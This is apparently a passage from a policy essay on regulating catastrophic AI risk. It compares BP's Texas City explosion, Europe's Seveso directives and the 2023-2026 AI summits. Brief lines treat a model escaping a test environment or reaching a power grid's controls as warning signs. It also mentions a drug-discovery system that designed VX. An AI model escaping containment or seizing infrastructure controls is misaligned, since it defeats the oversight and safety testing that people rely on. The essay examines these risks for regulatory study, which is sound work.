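A public body would have to choose the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration does this for aviation by setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. NIST could suggest limits for AI, but Congress or a regulator would have to make them binding.

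A framework can set hard limits on capability without estimating a probability. For example, it might bar companies from releasing a model that can black out a city unless testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The limit should include a safety margin, because a test may miss some of a model's abilities and users may improve the model later. If testers think a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds in 10% of its attacks, the company might have to act at 5%. The EU's Code requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

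Another remedy is to choose the action that does tolerably well across the range of probabilities. Climate and disaster planners call one version robust decision making. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost $50 million and cut the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by 90%. If the annual chance was only 1 in a million, the delay would prevent less than $1 million in expected losses, for a net loss of about $49 million. If it was 1 in 100, releasing the model on time would save the $50 million but add $9 billion in expected losses. A cautious official would delay because the possible loss from delaying is much smaller.

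This kind of reasoning can justify nearly any precaution if people are free to imagine a bad enough disaster. It needs a credible account of how the disaster would happen, such as a test in which the model reached the grid's controls. Barrett and colleagues make the more modest request that organisations look beyond the most likely scenarios and not drop a severe one just because they cannot yet measure its probability.

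### What BP was counting at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. A faulty instrument showed the liquid below nine feet and falling while it was rising toward 158 feet. About 7,600 gallons shot out of a connected stack in under two minutes, and an idling truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

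BP also paid for an independent review led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about accidents such as falls, and process safety is about keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. BP had greatly improved its injury rates and "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too, according to the panel's report, quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

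A refinery can have fewer minor injuries every year while its valves and alarms deteriorate. Releases of flammable vapour are a better measure of the danger. At one refinery, the same stack had already released vapour eight times, and the Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had investigated only three of those releases.

The government relied on similar numbers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The board concluded that this had reduced OSHA's attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents.

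One of BP's own safety plans for 2005 listed as a "key risk" that someone would be killed at its Texas City refinery within 12 to 18 months, but the company still did too little about it. An AI company might make the same mistake if it took a fall in offensive chatbot replies as evidence that criminals could not use its model to attack a power grid. Cases where the model escaped a test environment would be a better warning, even when nobody was hurt.

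Misleading statistics were only part of the cause. BP ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs in 1999 and asked for another 25% in 2004. The refinery had also cut the number of operators at the unit's control board from two to one. A company under that much pressure to cut costs might have neglected its equipment whichever statistics it tracked.

Texas City also suggests that dedicated rules alone would not solve the problem, because the United States already had them. Since 1992, OSHA's Process Safety Management standard had required plants with very dangerous materials to analyse hazards, maintain equipment and review changes. The board's investigators thought full compliance would probably have prevented the explosion. But BP was 13 years late with a required study of the tower's pressure relief system, and OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection of the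 refinery, in 1998. Nationally, OSHA carried out such inspections at about one in 500 high-hazard plants a year.

OSHA had planned long inspections by specially trained teams. Between 1995 and 2005 it completed nine of them in the industries it targeted, none at a refinery. Contra Costa County in California, which had its own safety ordinance and a staff of five engineers, inspected each of its plants every three years. The separate standard was sound, but OSHA, a general agency without enough specialists, had put its more frequent work ahead of enforcing it.

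### Separate duties under Europe's Seveso law

European law treats major industrial hazards separately from ordinary workplace dangers. A 1989 directive requires every employer to assess and reduce risks to workers, whether they run an office or an oil refinery. The Seveso directives, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, add duties for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The first dates from 1982 and the current one, Seveso III, from 2012.

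The extra duties depend on quantity. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with at least 25 tonnes is in the upper tier. Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report showing that the operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary precautions. The operator needs an emergency plan for the site, and the local authorities need one for the surrounding area.

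Inspectors normally have to visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. If a site's precautions are seriously deficient, the authorities must stop it from operating. They do not have to show that an explosion is imminent, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the US Secretary of Commerce to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

An operator cannot meet its duty to write a safety report by lowering its injury rate, so it has to consider the risk of an explosion separately. The ordinary rules still apply, so a chemical company has to prevent falls on its stairs as well as leaks from its chlorine tanks. One regulator can also enforce both sets of rules. Britain's Health and Safety Executive enforces general workplace law and shares responsibility for major hazards with the environmental regulators. The Chemical Safety Board reported that the executive had 105 inspectors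 for high-hazard sites in 2007, although Britain's oil and chemical industry was much smaller than America's.

An AI law could copy this structure by keeping NIST's steps for everyone and also requiring a safety report for the most dangerous models. The hard part would be setting an equivalent of the 25-tonne threshold, because a tonne of chlorine stays equally poisonous over time, while developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of training compute.

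### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four international AI summits moved from a narrow agenda to a broad one between 2023 and 2026, so they are a rough test of whether breadth dilutes attention to catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Agenda | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | A declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; an international scientific report |
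| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Companies would publish safety policies and define intolerable risks; they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; no new limits on catastrophic risk |
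| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI | Voluntary company commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

Companies were supposed to deliver on their Seoul promises at the Paris summit. Several published their policies in time, as Murray mentions in AI Frontiers. But governments did not use the summit to judge whether the policies were good enough or to ask for anything stricter.

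Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about security risks. Unions and rights groups had used the same phrase about the Bletchley summit, for nearly the opposite reason. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. The United States also refused, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

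Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, said beforehand that the organisers did not want to talk only about risks. For countries with few frontier developers, jobs and access to AI were reasonable subjects for a summit.

The sequence fits the dilution argument, because governments and companies made specific promises about catastrophic risk when it had a summit to itself and added little once it shared the programme with several other subjects. But the effect of the broader agenda is hard to separate from other causes. A new American administration had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and governments were competing for AI investment. They might have lost interest in limits on frontier models even if the agenda had stayed narrow.

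Some specialist work also continued. Editions of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley came out before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the 2026 edition covers technical safeguards and the problems specific to models whose weights anyone can download. A broad programme can include expert work on catastrophe if somebody has the job of producing it. However, the report only describes the evidence and does not oblige companies to act on it.

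### Dedicated rules can fail too

The summits are also evidence against relying on a separate process. The Bletchley summit began a forum for frontier risk, but within 15 months a new host had changed its purpose, and nothing in the Bletchley declaration prevented this. A statute is harder to change, but legislators can amend it, raise its thresholds or refuse to fund its inspectors. Developers have also weakened some of the pledges in their own safety policies, even though those policies deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk.

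Regulatory capture is a particular danger when a regulator has to hire from the few companies it oversees. A general regulator also hears from hospitals, banks and consumer groups, so no single industry is as important to it. That protection is weaker if only the same few AI developers understand the models.

Dedicated rules can also miss dangers outside their definitions. In 2001 an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed about 30 people, although the Seveso rules already applied to the site. Ammonium nitrate that had failed the plant's quality standards exploded, and the directive's categories did not properly cover this material until the EU added it in 2003.

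AI's equivalent might be a small specialised model. Kolt cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons. In less than six hours on the researchers' own server, it designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. To turn a design into a weapon, somebody would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the poison safely. But a law that covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would not apply to the owners of such a system, whereas Barrett and colleagues, in their additions to NIST's framework, would ask them to look for misuse.

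A catastrophe could also begin with an ordinary use of AI. Barrett and colleagues give the example of correlated failures, in which systems in several essential services fail together. Suppose 200 electricity companies use the same modest model to schedule repairs. After an update, the model misreads a common sensor and postpones urgent transformer repairs at every company. During the next heatwave the transformers fail, and several cities lose power for weeks.

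A model used by 200 electricity companies could fail at all of them without an attack, even if no frontier developer had trained it. A frontier law would probably not apply in that case. Each company might have judged its own risk to be small, since it could normally borrow equipment and engineers from its neighbours. Under a general framework, each company would at least be expected to plan for the model's failure, but somebody would also have to notice that all 200 had bought the same model.
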